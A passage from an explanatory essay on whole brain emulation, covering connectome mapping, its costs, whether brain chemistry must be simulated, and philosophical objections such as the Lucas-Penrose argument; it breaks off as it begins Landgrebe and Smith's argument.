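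About two weeks after the announcement, neuroscientists at the University of Washington showed how little a video of this kind can prove. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used a worm's connectome to control a fly's body. They fed signals from 148 sensors in the body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, rewarding it for copying the movements of real flies.

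The result walked very much like a fly, even though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues call their model "scientifically meaningless" and say that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's connectome, because all the learning took place in the network that controlled the legs. Their experiment shows that realistic walking is no evidence that Eon's brain model contributed anything, though it may have. A better test would be to shuffle the connections in Eon's model and see whether the fly still found and ate its food.

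With a newer map, researchers can leave out fewer parts. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons in all. Its release in September 2026 led hobbyists to post videos of "fly brains" playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. The Beat Saber fly had practised only one track, hardly used its vision and couldn't play others. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or altered the connectome until it produced the desired behaviour. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that getting from sensation to movement through an intact connectome "remains a research-grade problem".

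### Fish, mice and people

Larval zebrafish are small and transparent, so researchers can observe activity in most of the brain. One team recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish as it performed tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. Such paired data are very rare, and they are useful because they show both how the neurons connect and what they do. Schons expected the connectome to be finished in 2026. Models of smaller zebrafish circuits already predict how the fish holds its eyes steady and how it follows a moving scene.

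The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software, but people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Modellers have simulated a column of mouse visual cortex with about 50,000 neurons. They generally set the connections in such models using statistical rules, because they have no complete map to copy.

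The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it contains about 16,000 identified cells and that people have fully checked 104 of them.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. They simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed, which would take about ten hours. According to Schons, they guessed the connections from an MRI scan, which can't show individual neurons, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The run showed that computers can handle a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but the network wasn't a copy of anyone's brain.

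### The cost of a mouse connectome

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, producing about 500 petabytes of images at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Checking the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, more than 95 per cent of the total. The whole project might take 17 years.

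Checking costs so much because mouse neurons are large and have many branches. Schons says that a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check a fly neuron but can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At 40 hours each, 70 million neurons would take a million people more than a year of full-time work. He puts the current cost at about $1,000 per rodent neuron, or $70 billion for the brain, so Wellcome seems to have assumed some improvement in its estimate.

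Automated tracing has improved a great deal since. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, which uses a neural network trained on thousands of correctly traced neurons. The network checks whether joining two fragments would produce something that looks like a real neuron, and it rejects many errors that people used to have to find. Schons says that this cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. That would reduce Wellcome's estimate for the cost of checking to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as the imaging.

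Two other methods may help. Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging it up to twenty times. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish objects much less than 200 nanometres apart, but after a twentyfold expansion it can distinguish objects that were originally 10 nanometres apart. The non-profit E11 Bio is also developing protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own combination of colours, so that software can recognise two distant fragments as parts of the same cell.

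Schons thinks these advances could cut the cost of a mouse connectome to $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he says the first would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Both figures are forecasts, because nobody has yet used these methods on a whole mouse brain. He estimates that the first human connectome would cost around $100 billion, scaling up from the mouse because a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons.

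He expects a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. To reach the last figure, he must be assuming that mapping will become much cheaper. He also says the human emulation could easily arrive 20 to 50 years later, so the date is little more than an informed guess.

### Can emulation skip understanding?

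Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it works, but would need a database of its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. For instance, if thinking depends on large groups of neurons firing in rhythm, a model with the right parts and rules will produce that rhythm even if its builders don't know that it matters.

They add that researchers need some understanding to decide which data to collect and to test the result. But they still expect an emulation to require far less understanding than a full theory of the mind would.

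The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagrees. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he accepts that researchers should start by mapping a human connectome, but he then wants them to work out what each circuit does, write programs that do the same jobs, and fill in one person's memories and habits from the scan.

One of his examples concerns the brain cells that release the hormone oxytocin in nursing mammals. While the young suckle, these cells all fire together every few minutes, and the resulting pulse of oxytocin makes the milk flow. No synapses or electrical junctions link the cells, so a connectome wouldn't show how they coordinate. Researchers took decades to build a model that produced the pulses from the properties of the cells. They found that the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive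 signals, and that these chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue. But someone who only wanted to reproduce the function could have programmed a pulse every few minutes during suckling without knowing how the cells produce it.

Modellers can also overlook slow changes in neurons. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food will avoid that food, and chemical changes in certain neurons seem to make this possible. These changes begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and some last about eight hours, so a laboratory that measured the neurons' responses over a few seconds would miss them.

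Sandberg and Bostrom could fairly reply that both examples involve missing parts or rules, and that they never claimed an incomplete list would be enough. But Byrnes's main point is about how modellers would discover that their list was incomplete. The oxytocin researchers knew they had more to find because they knew what the cells were supposed to do and their models didn't do it. Modellers who don't know what a circuit is for can't check their work this way.

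Researchers could instead compare the model's activity with recordings of the same cells. If the real cells fire in bursts and the model's don't, the model is missing something, even if nobody knows what the bursts are for. This works well for flies and fish, where researchers can record a large share of the brain, but much less well for people. Even a clear mismatch doesn't show what is missing or whether it matters.

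The economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes, is more optimistic. He argues that brain cells evolved to process signals reliably, so the signals should be largely separate from the cell's other processes. He cites artificial ears and eyes as evidence that we can reproduce the signals and ignore the rest. But the engineers who built artificial ears knew what ears are for, so this example fits Byrnes's method at least as well as Hanson's.

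Both sides mention a circuit of about thirty neurons that controls the stomach muscles of lobsters and crabs. Sandberg and Bostrom list it among the few systems that have been modelled at close to their real complexity. Byrnes quotes a book which says that researchers still can't fully explain how the circuit works after decades of studying its wiring, though he admits he hasn't checked this. Both statements could be true, because researchers can build a detailed model of a circuit without being able to explain how it works. It would be more useful to test whether the model behaves correctly in conditions its builders didn't use to adjust it.

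Shiu's fly model is some evidence against Byrnes's argument, since its builders didn't tell it which neurons matter for feeding. But they chose a behaviour that biologists already understood fairly well, which is how they knew the model was right. Byrnes's argument seems strong as a warning about the human brain, where there is more to discover and much less chance to check, but it doesn't show that copying without understanding must fail. As a compromise, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest collecting every kind of data from small animals, using it to learn how structure determines function, and applying the lessons to brains that nobody can record in full.

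### What would count as success?

The easiest standard to meet is matching recordings. A public benchmark based on the zebrafish data tests how well models predict what the fish's neurons will do next from their recent activity. A model could do well by learning which neurons tend to fire together, without having the right connections between them. A model would be more convincing if it also predicted the effect of silencing a neuron, as the fly model did for a few circuits.

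The worm that walked like a fly shows that matching behaviour can be easier, although it sounds more demanding. An artificial network can learn to copy almost any movement given enough examples. Behaviour is better evidence when the situation is new, so it matters that the Beat Saber fly couldn't play a second track.

The hardest standard for an emulation to meet is learning as the original would have. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training a snail or an insect before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still gives the trained response, which would test whether the scan had captured a memory. Researchers could also teach the emulation something new and compare its progress with that of similar living animals. An emulated person with fixed synapses might hold a sensible conversation, but would form no lasting memory of it and couldn't learn algebra over a year.

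Schons thinks that any real emulation must include the wiring, the neurons' activity, the effects of hormones and of cells other than neurons, and the changes in wiring that come with experience. No existing model of any animal includes all four.

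## Must the brain's chemistry be simulated, and what would that cost?

Models built from a connectome usually treat each neuron as a simple electrical device and leave out nearly all of its chemistry. The physicist Richard Jones thinks that no emulation of a person could succeed this way. He gave his reasons in Soft Machines' *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a long post on his blog prompted by the 2014 film *Transcendence*. His argument has four steps:

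1. Brains process information with molecules.
2. No higher level of description, such as that of neurons and synapses, is cleanly separated from the molecules.
3. So an accurate simulation of a brain must simulate its molecules.
4. No foreseeable computer could do that.

The first step is hard to dispute. An ion channel is a protein that opens or closes a pore by changing shape when the voltage across a cell's membrane changes. Other proteins change shape to release a chemical at a synapse, detect it on the other side, and strengthen or weaken the synapse afterwards. An amoeba has no neurons, but it finds food using networks of such proteins. Jones regards neurons as a later refinement of the same machinery.

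But a laptop also computes by moving electrons, and we can predict what a spreadsheet will do without simulating them. The argument therefore depends on its second step, which Jones supports by comparing the brain with a phone's processor. No two processors are identical atom by atom, but engineers can predict what they will do because they designed the transistors to switch sharply between on and off, so that small differences between atoms don't affect the result. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect it to have a "digital abstraction layer". He adds that the brain's activity keeps altering its hardware by changing which synapses exist and how strong they are.

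### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *Reply to Jones on Ems* ("ems" is his word for emulations). He says that evolution does design things, often in modules. Bodies have separate organs, one main type of muscle for many kinds of movement, and one blood system that carries almost everything. Engineers also make chips whose connections can change while they run, so changing connections don't by themselves prevent emulation. He says Jones's argument would apply equally to bones and lungs, which also consist of molecules, but engineers have modelled organs and built working replacements without simulating the molecules. His favourite example is the artificial ear, which about 200,000 people had when he wrote.

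A cochlear implant typically uses about 20 electrodes in place of some 3,500 sensory cells. Many people who lose their hearing as adults can follow a conversation with one, which refutes any general claim that a biological signal processor works only if we reproduce its molecules. But music usually sounds poor through an implant, and users need months of practice while the rest of the brain adapts to the new signals. An emulation would have no living brain to compensate for its faults. Much of the cortex also has to change to perform its function, unlike the ear, whose function is fairly fixed.

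Jones complained on Twitter that Hanson preferred to argue from authority, and Hanson replied that he could say little in response to "generic skepticism". Both have a point. The brain could have separate levels even though nobody designed it, but we can't infer from the body's organs where the levels are inside a neuron.

### The cost of simulating every atom

In the most extreme case, a simulation would have to follow every atom. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and is mostly water, so it contains about 1.4 × 10^26 atoms. The fastest chemical bonds vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), so the simulation has to advance about two femtoseconds at a time, or 5 × 10^14 steps for each second of brain activity. At every step, the computer needs roughly a thousand operations to work out how each atom's neighbours push and pull it:

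1.4 × 10^26 atoms × 5 × 10^14 steps × 10^3 operations = 7 × 10^43 operations, or about 10^44

The fastest scientific supercomputers are exascale machines, which perform about 10^18 operations a second. Such a machine would need more than 10^18 years to simulate one second of a whole brain atom by atom, which is over 100 million times the age of the universe. Simulating one second of a single small synapse, which contains some ten billion atoms, would take about 160 years.

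Better hardware would not reduce the energy use enough. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. Even if each operation erased only one bit and the computer were otherwise perfectly efficient, simulating one second of brain activity would use as much energy as humanity now uses in about 300 years. A computer that never erased information could in theory avoid this limit, but nobody has built a useful one.

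These figures are for simulations that treat atoms as balls that attract and repel each other according to fixed formulas, which is already a large simplification. An exact quantum simulation would be far more demanding. We can describe 300 coins on a table by listing whether each is heads or tails. But 300 quantum particles with two states each can be in a combination of all 2^300 possible arrangements, and an exact description needs a number for each arrangement. That is about 2 × 10^90 numbers, far more than the about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

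Chemists avoid this problem by approximating:

- Density functional theory calculates how densely electrons are spread through space, instead of considering every possible arrangement of them. With the usual methods, doubling the number of electrons makes the calculation about eight times as long.
- Molecular dynamics ignores individual electrons and moves whole atoms, as in the calculation above.
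- Reaction models ignore individual atoms and track only how much of each chemical is present, for instance how much calcium has entered a synapse.

A quantum computer could store the state of 300 two-state particles in 300 quantum bits, and Seth Lloyd showed in 1996 that such a machine could simulate most realistic physical systems without the exponential growth in computing resources. But it would still need at least one quantum bit per particle, or more than 10^26 for a brain, and it would still have to simulate every moment of the brain's activity. Quantum computers are more likely to help by calculating how a single receptor behaves, which modellers can then use in a model that needs less computation.

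There is also little reason to think an emulation needs exact quantum mechanics. In their roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence that the brain uses quantum effects beyond those of ordinary chemistry. They cite estimates that delicate quantum states in the brain would last at most 10^-13 seconds, far too briefly to influence a neuron's firing. Jones also doubts that the brain is a quantum computer.

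### Cheaper levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many operations per second an emulation would need at different levels of detail. The last two columns below show how long an ideal exascale machine would take to simulate one second of brain activity, and how much power a computer would need to run the emulation in real time. The power figures assume 60 billion operations per joule, about what efficient supercomputers now achieve.

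| What the model tracks | Operations a second | Exascale machine's time | Power to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 millisecond | 17 kilowatts |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 | 1 second | 17 megawatts |
| Voltages and ion channels along each branch | 10^22 | 3 hours | 170 gigawatts |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10^25 | 4 months | 170 terawatts |
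| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^26 | 3 years | 1,700 terawatts |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^17 years | over 400,000 Suns |

An emulation that tracked small molecules would need about 170 terawatts to run in real time, more than eight times the roughly 20 terawatts that humanity uses in total. It could run a thousand times more slowly on 170 gigawatts, but it would then take a thousand years to learn what a person learns in one.

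The estimates in the table's middle rows are rough. For example, an appendix to the roadmap gives only 1.2 × 10^18 operations a second for a model of voltages and ion channels. This seems to be a mistake, because the figure it uses for each compartment of a cell is the number of operations needed to simulate a millisecond, not a second. Correcting it gives about 10^21, a tenth of the figure in the table.

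Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when each level of simulation would become affordable. They expected a billion dollars to buy 10^18 operations a second in about 2023, based on the price trend for ordinary computers. This was a good forecast, since the first official exascale computer, Frontier, appeared in 2022 and cost roughly $600 million. Their more optimistic forecast, based on supercomputers, was 2008. If the trend for ordinary computers continued, simulating voltages and ion channels would become affordable in about 2049, and simulating small molecules in about 2068.

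In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most of the experts expected that an emulation would have to simulate the brain at a level of detail between individual spikes and small molecules. Two thought the first emulations might have to track the states or positions of groups of proteins. That might take 10^30 operations a second, which is still ten trillion times fewer than simulating individual molecules would take. People who attend such a workshop are probably more optimistic about emulation than most neuroscientists.

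Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, arrived at much lower figures, partly because he asked only how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, whether or not the program worked like one. He consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and concluded that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He thought more than 10^21 was unlikely to be needed.

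One of his four methods counts the signals that pass between neurons:

- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- Each receives a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second, on average.
- Responding to a spike, and learning from it, takes 1 to 100 operations.

The low figures multiply to 10^13 operations a second and the high ones to 10^17. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a spiking model is higher because it includes updating each of 10^15 connections a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives. Carlsmith argues that the brain's other kinds of signalling would not add much computation, because they are mostly slower.

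An ordinary AI chip can perform about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. If Carlsmith is right, we already have enough computing power to match a brain's abilities, though we may still lack the right software. But his estimate doesn't apply to a copy of a brain, because the copy has to use the brain's own methods, however inefficient they are for a computer.

### Molecular noise

A system has scale separation when we can predict its behaviour at one level without tracking the level below. In Sandberg and Bostrom's example, we can predict a laser's beam without following each atom that emits light. Turbulent water lacks scale separation, because small eddies keep affecting the larger flow. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no scale separation at any level. They also mention an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an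 animal's decision, so small disturbances in a brain can have large effects.

Jones emphasises that the brain's molecular processes are random, because water molecules constantly bombard every protein. This randomness is one of the best arguments against having to track each molecule. If Bob's ability to multiply depended on the exact positions of the molecules in his brain, he would lose it in far less than a millionth of a second. Since he keeps it for decades, his brain must produce reliable results even though its parts are unreliable.

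It does so partly by averaging. Suppose a patch of membrane has 10,000 ion channels and each is independently open half the time. On average 5,000 are open, and the typical variation is √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50 channels, or 1 per cent of the average. A model can calculate the average and add a random variation of the right size, without tracking which channels are open.

Averaging works less well when only a few molecules are involved. Sandberg and Bostrom note that some genes and synapses are sensitive to so few molecules that one chance event can switch a gene on or off. A model can handle this too by generating the event at random with the right probability, and as Hanson says, randomness is easy to emulate.

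Jones speculates that the brain's randomness comes from quantum fluctuations and suggests, "only very tentatively", that this might make uploading impossible in principle. This randomness would at most stop the copy from making exactly the same choices as the original, and Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker standard for an emulation allows for that kind of noise. Soft Machines requires a simulation to accurately predict an individual's future behaviour, but if that rules out any random variation, even a perfect biological copy of that person would fail.

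The noise argument is therefore a strong reason not to simulate individual molecules, which removes the largest number in the table, but it is a much weaker reason not to simulate concentrations. If a burst of activity attaches phosphate groups to hundreds of proteins at a synapse, the random motion of any one protein hardly matters, but the change they share could last for hours and affect how the synapse behaves. That shared change carries information, so a model that left it out might go wrong.

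### Replacing a neuron with a simpler model

In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how far a neuron can be simplified. They used a detailed computer model of a large cell from a rat's cortex, which calculated voltages and ion channels along the cell's branches. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, from the signals arriving at the cell's synapses, when it would fire to the nearest millisecond. A network needed five to eight layers to do this well. When they removed one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

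This is evidence for scale separation, because the network reproduced the spikes accurately without calculating any ion channels. It also shows that the 2024 fruit fly model simplified neurons crudely by treating them as devices that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. But the network was imitating another model that omitted most of the cell's chemistry, so the experiment can't show whether that chemistry matters.

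The replacement network also needed a lot of computation. It used about ten million adjustable numbers every millisecond, which comes to roughly 10^10 operations a second for one neuron and 10^21 for a brain. The corrected estimate for simulating the voltages and ion channels directly is about the same, though artificial neural networks run very efficiently on AI chips.

Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, recorded from the auditory cortex of living squirrel monkeys while playing human speech and monkey calls. Each electrode picked up spikes from a small group of neurons. Artificial networks that had learned to process speech could predict how many spikes a group would fire in periods of 50 milliseconds or less. For some groups, the networks accounted for nearly all of the explainable variance, which is the part of the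 response that is the same each time the animal hears the same sound.

These networks contained no chemistry, so at least some cortical responses can be predicted without it. But predicting how neurons respond to sounds over a short recording is much easier than predicting what they will do after a night's sleep, a dose of caffeine or a month of piano lessons, when slow chemical changes are likely to matter more. The result also applies to only some of the groups.

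Sandberg and Bostrom propose a more direct test. Researchers would build the most detailed model they could of a small circuit, then simplify it step by step until its behaviour changed noticeably. The detailed model would have to be accurate, so they would need to check it against living tissue over days as well as seconds.

### Chemical signals

Chemicals can carry signals in the brain without passing through a synapse. Small molecules such as nitric oxide pass through cell membranes and can travel 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres. Dopamine can affect synapses about 0.02 millimetres from where a neuron released it. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, pass waves of calcium to one another and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Neurons also switch genes on and off in response to activity, and long-term memory usually requires them to make new proteins.

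A model that leaves out all of this would probably go wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves say that modelling all the neuromodulators is "probably crucial", since they affect mood, learning and perception. But including these processes doesn't have to be expensive in computing terms, because most of them are slow or spread over fairly large distances. Suppose we divide the brain into cubes 10 micrometres across, and a hundred times a second update the level of 200 chemicals in each cube, at ten operations per update:

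1.4 × 10^12 cubes × 200 chemicals × 100 updates × 10 operations ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second

An exascale computer could do this in real time with capacity to spare. Tracking 20,000 genes in each of the brain's roughly 170 billion cells once a second would take even less computing power. Finding out what each chemical does to each type of cell is harder, and depends on experiments and scanning rather than computing power.

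The chemistry *inside* neurons takes more computation to simulate, because there are so many small compartments. The figure of 10^25 operations a second comes from assuming 10^16 compartments with a hundred chemicals in each, all updated 10,000 times a second. Many of these chemicals change over seconds or minutes, so updating them less often might reduce the computation by a factor of a thousand or more. Nobody knows how much of this chemistry an emulation would need.

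### Would evolution have kept the levels separate?

Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), gives a more developed argument than Jones for the second step. She says that keeping levels separate is wasteful. For example, holding your forearm up or down conveys one bit. Its angle could convey far more, but the code would then depend on how arms move and would be harder to transfer to, say, a lamp. Digital computers are designed with this kind of waste so that their programs will run on any suitable hardware, and they use more energy on cooling to keep heat from disturbing the results. Brains use a lot of energy and their programs never had to run on other hardware, so evolution should have produced brains that use every physical property that can carry information with little energy.

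She concludes that the brain is "practically medium dependent", meaning that a description detailed enough to account for everything the brain is known to do could not feasibly run on a fundamentally different material. Each neuron has a set of chemical sensors, and she thinks only the original chemistry can efficiently reproduce what they do.

The argument gives a good reason to expect that some chemistry matters. But organisms also need reliability, and separate levels have sometimes evolved to provide it. Neurons use all-or-nothing spikes over long distances because a graded signal would fade, even though spikes use a lot of energy. DNA stores information in four letters, and nearly the same code works in bacteria and people. Chirimuuta accepts that noise limits how many physical properties a cell can use, but she doesn't show where that limit lies.

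Chirimuuta herself cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. She leaves it to others to estimate how much computing power it would take to simulate the chemistry of a neural circuit. Without such an estimate, her conclusion that human-like general intelligence is infeasible on digital hardware is premature. By "human-like" she means that it has consciousness and understanding and works roughly as the brain does, so her conclusion would not rule out a machine that matched human abilities by other means.

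### Memory in molecules

Most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories mainly by changing its synapses. The psychologist Randy Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam King have argued that it must also store them in another way. The neuroscientist Hessameddin Akhlaghpour explains their reasoning and adds his own in *Hessameddin Akhlaghpour outlines how RNA may implement universal computation* (Middlebrooks, 2024). An ant that wanders in search of food can head straight home, so it must keep a running record of its distance and direction from home. A computer would do this by writing a number into memory and reading it back. Akhlaghpour says nobody can write a specific number into a synapse or read one out.

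Akhlaghpour suggests that RNA would suit the task better. RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which cells use to carry copies of genes, among other things. The chain resembles a string of symbols, and he thinks cells could process these strings in a Turing-universal way. He points out that the neural networks known to be Turing-universal in the 1990s needed impossibly precise settings, so the smallest error would ruin the computation.

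Some evidence suggests that single cells can store more than a connection strength. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues trained cells in the cerebellum of ferrets by stimulating the fibres that lead into them and, after a fixed delay, sending a second signal. The cells learned to pause their firing at about the right moment, although nothing in the first signal marked the time. The researchers concluded that the cell itself stored the interval. The experiment doesn't show that the cell used RNA to store it, and a chemical reaction of the right speed might work too. Gallistel wants a memory store more stable than a synapse, but mammalian cells break down most of their messenger RNA within hours.

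If memories were stored in RNA, present methods of copying a person would fail, because a connectome would miss the memories and a scan would have to read molecules inside billions of cells. But RNA storage would help the case for scale separation, because a string of letters is the kind of digital level that Jones says the brain lacks. A computer could process the letters without simulating their atoms. If each of 86 billion neurons had 200,000 such molecules and rewrote every one at 50 letters a second, about as fast as the enzymes that copy RNA can work, there would be roughly 10^18 changes a second, no more than Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spikes.

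### Copying a person or copying an ability

Jones is most confident that nobody alive today will be uploaded, and less certain about whether uploading will ever be possible. By uploading, he means copying an *individual*. Chemistry matters more for this than for a species-generic emulation, which has to think and learn like a person but needn't be anyone in particular.

Suppose Ann's memory of her grandmother depends on the chemical state of a few million synapses, and a scan fails to record that state. The emulation would not be a faithful copy of Ann. But if the modellers filled in typical values and used the right rules for how synapses change, the emulation might still be able to learn French or algebra.

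Human brains tolerate a good deal of chemical variation. Billions of people with different genes, diets and hormone levels can all learn a language. If general intelligence needed an exact chemical state, it would be very rare. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention patients who recovered after cold water stopped their brain activity, so brain activity doesn't need to be continuous either.

Although the brain tolerates ordinary chemical variation, some chemical changes do impair intelligence. A general anaesthetic removes the ability to think within a minute without altering the wiring. In phenylketonuria, a fault in one gene stops a child from breaking down a common component of protein, and without treatment this usually causes severe intellectual disability. An emulation might therefore tolerate wrong amounts of many chemicals but fail because it lacked one essential mechanism. Copying only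 the ability to think reduces the chemical data that a scan has to collect, but modellers would still need to know the chemical rules.

### Does the brain's energy efficiency rule out emulation?

Chirimuuta builds on the philosopher Paul Thagard's 2022 argument against substrate independence, the claim that minds don't depend on what they are made of. Thagard reasons that real information processing depends on energy and energy use depends on the material, so information processing depends on the material. Philosophers who treat the mind as a program tend to ignore this, because a Turing machine is an abstract model that uses no energy.

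Thagard notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. He cites an estimate that an artificial neural network of the same size, running on ordinary computers, would need half a gigawatt. That is 25 million times as much, and comparable to the output of a nuclear power station. Chips designed to work more like neurons would need less.

The energy argument shows that the material affects how much energy thinking takes, but it doesn't show that another material can't think. A petrol car and an electric car can make the same journey using different amounts of energy. Thagard admits that his argument is not strictly deductive and that it doesn't rule out artificial intelligence. Half a gigawatt is also no longer out of reach, since companies are building AI data centres that draw more.

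However, a simulation can require so much computing power and energy that it is effectively impossible. Chirimuuta suggests treating a computation as physically impossible if it would need something like a planet-sized computer and all the Sun's energy for a billion years. Simulating a brain molecule by molecule would come close to that standard, since at current efficiency one simulated hour would use the Sun's entire output for about 50 years. Simulating only spikes would need a large supercomputer. Most of the experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop expected the necessary level of detail to lie between these two, where the requirements range from one supercomputer to several times humanity's present energy use.

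## Would an accurate emulation be intelligent?

Suppose that researchers overcome the problems of scanning, modelling and cost, and switch on an accurate emulation of Ann's brain. Most people would expect it to be as intelligent as Ann. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the reasoning behind this expectation:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
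3. If we emulate this machine, there will be artificial intelligence.
4. So there will be artificial intelligence before long, unless something stops us from using that capacity.

The philosopher David Chalmers defines a machine as any complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Hearts and kidneys seem to be machines in this sense. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries. Disasters, lack of interest and deliberate bans are among the things that might stop us.

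He supports the second premise by saying that we can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as we like, and so can emulate any machine made of them. This is a reason to think emulation is possible, but it is little help in predicting when. No foreseeable computer could simulate every atom in a brain, so emulation within centuries depends on a coarser model being good enough.

The third premise is close to being true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour and defines an emulation as a simulation detailed enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. But whether an emulation would be generally intelligent depends on how close the approximation is. A model might reproduce Ann's small talk but be unable to learn anything new. To be generally intelligent, it would have to change with experience roughly as she does.

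### Is the brain only a machine?

René Descartes thought that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. If he was right, an emulation could copy every physical detail of the brain and still go wrong, because it would lack whatever the mind contributes.

Chalmers is a milder dualist. He thinks consciousness is something beyond the brain's physical properties, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects the brain in a way that nobody could emulate. He admits the matter isn't entirely settled. Even a non-physical mind might follow regular rules, and modellers who discovered them could add them to the program.

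Another objection, from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, is that people don't think by following explicit rules. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear without consulting any. This was a serious problem for programmers who tried to write down common sense as a list of rules. But as Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might still be a mechanical system of a different kind, such as a network of simple connected units. An emulation would be a program for running such a network. Its rules would describe how neurons affect each other, so programmers wouldn't have to write rules for skills like driving.

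### Gödel's theorem

A more technical objection comes from mathematical logic. Take any fixed set of axioms and rules, F, strong enough for simple arithmetic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that in effect states "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So if F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove G, and G is therefore true.

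Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues that every machine is a physical version of a formal system, so for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a sentence that the machine can't produce as true but "which we can see to be true". He concludes that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that his argument would also mean that no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a human being. If he is right, an emulation of Ann would fail at some mathematics that Ann can do.

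The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made to an earlier version of the argument in 1960, is that Ann can see that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. To assert G itself, she has to know that F is consistent, and for a complicated system she may have no way of knowing. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction. F would be far more complicated than Frege's system, because it would have to capture everything that Ann's brain could lead her to assert about arithmetic.

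That system may not be consistent anyway, since people contradict themselves. Lucas answered that human contradictions are slips, which people correct when they notice them, whereas every statement can be proved in an inconsistent formal system, including 1 = 2. But an emulation of Ann would make the same slips as Ann and correct them in the same way. The computer could calculate every neuron's voltage without error, and the emulation might still say that 7 × 8 is 54. Turing had made a similar point in a 1947 lecture, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

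People have blind spots like the machine's. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this doesn't show that Lucas was less intelligent than everyone else.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He accepts that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but thinks that mathematicians do something no algorithm can do, so he concludes that physics must include a process no algorithm can simulate. He thinks a future theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity would describe this process. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that it takes place in microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

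Chalmers replies that if Penrose is right, people could still build an artificial device that uses the same quantum process. This defends artificial intelligence well, but it doesn't defend emulation on an ordinary computer, which Penrose's theory would rule out. However, the case for the theory is weak. The main reason to look for such a process is the argument from Gödel's theorem, which has the gap described earlier, and no experiment has shown that the brain does anything uncomputable.

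### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In a 2023 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith attack the second premise without appealing to logic or exotic physics. They say that nobody can emulate a brain because nobody can model a system that complex. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument in eight steps:

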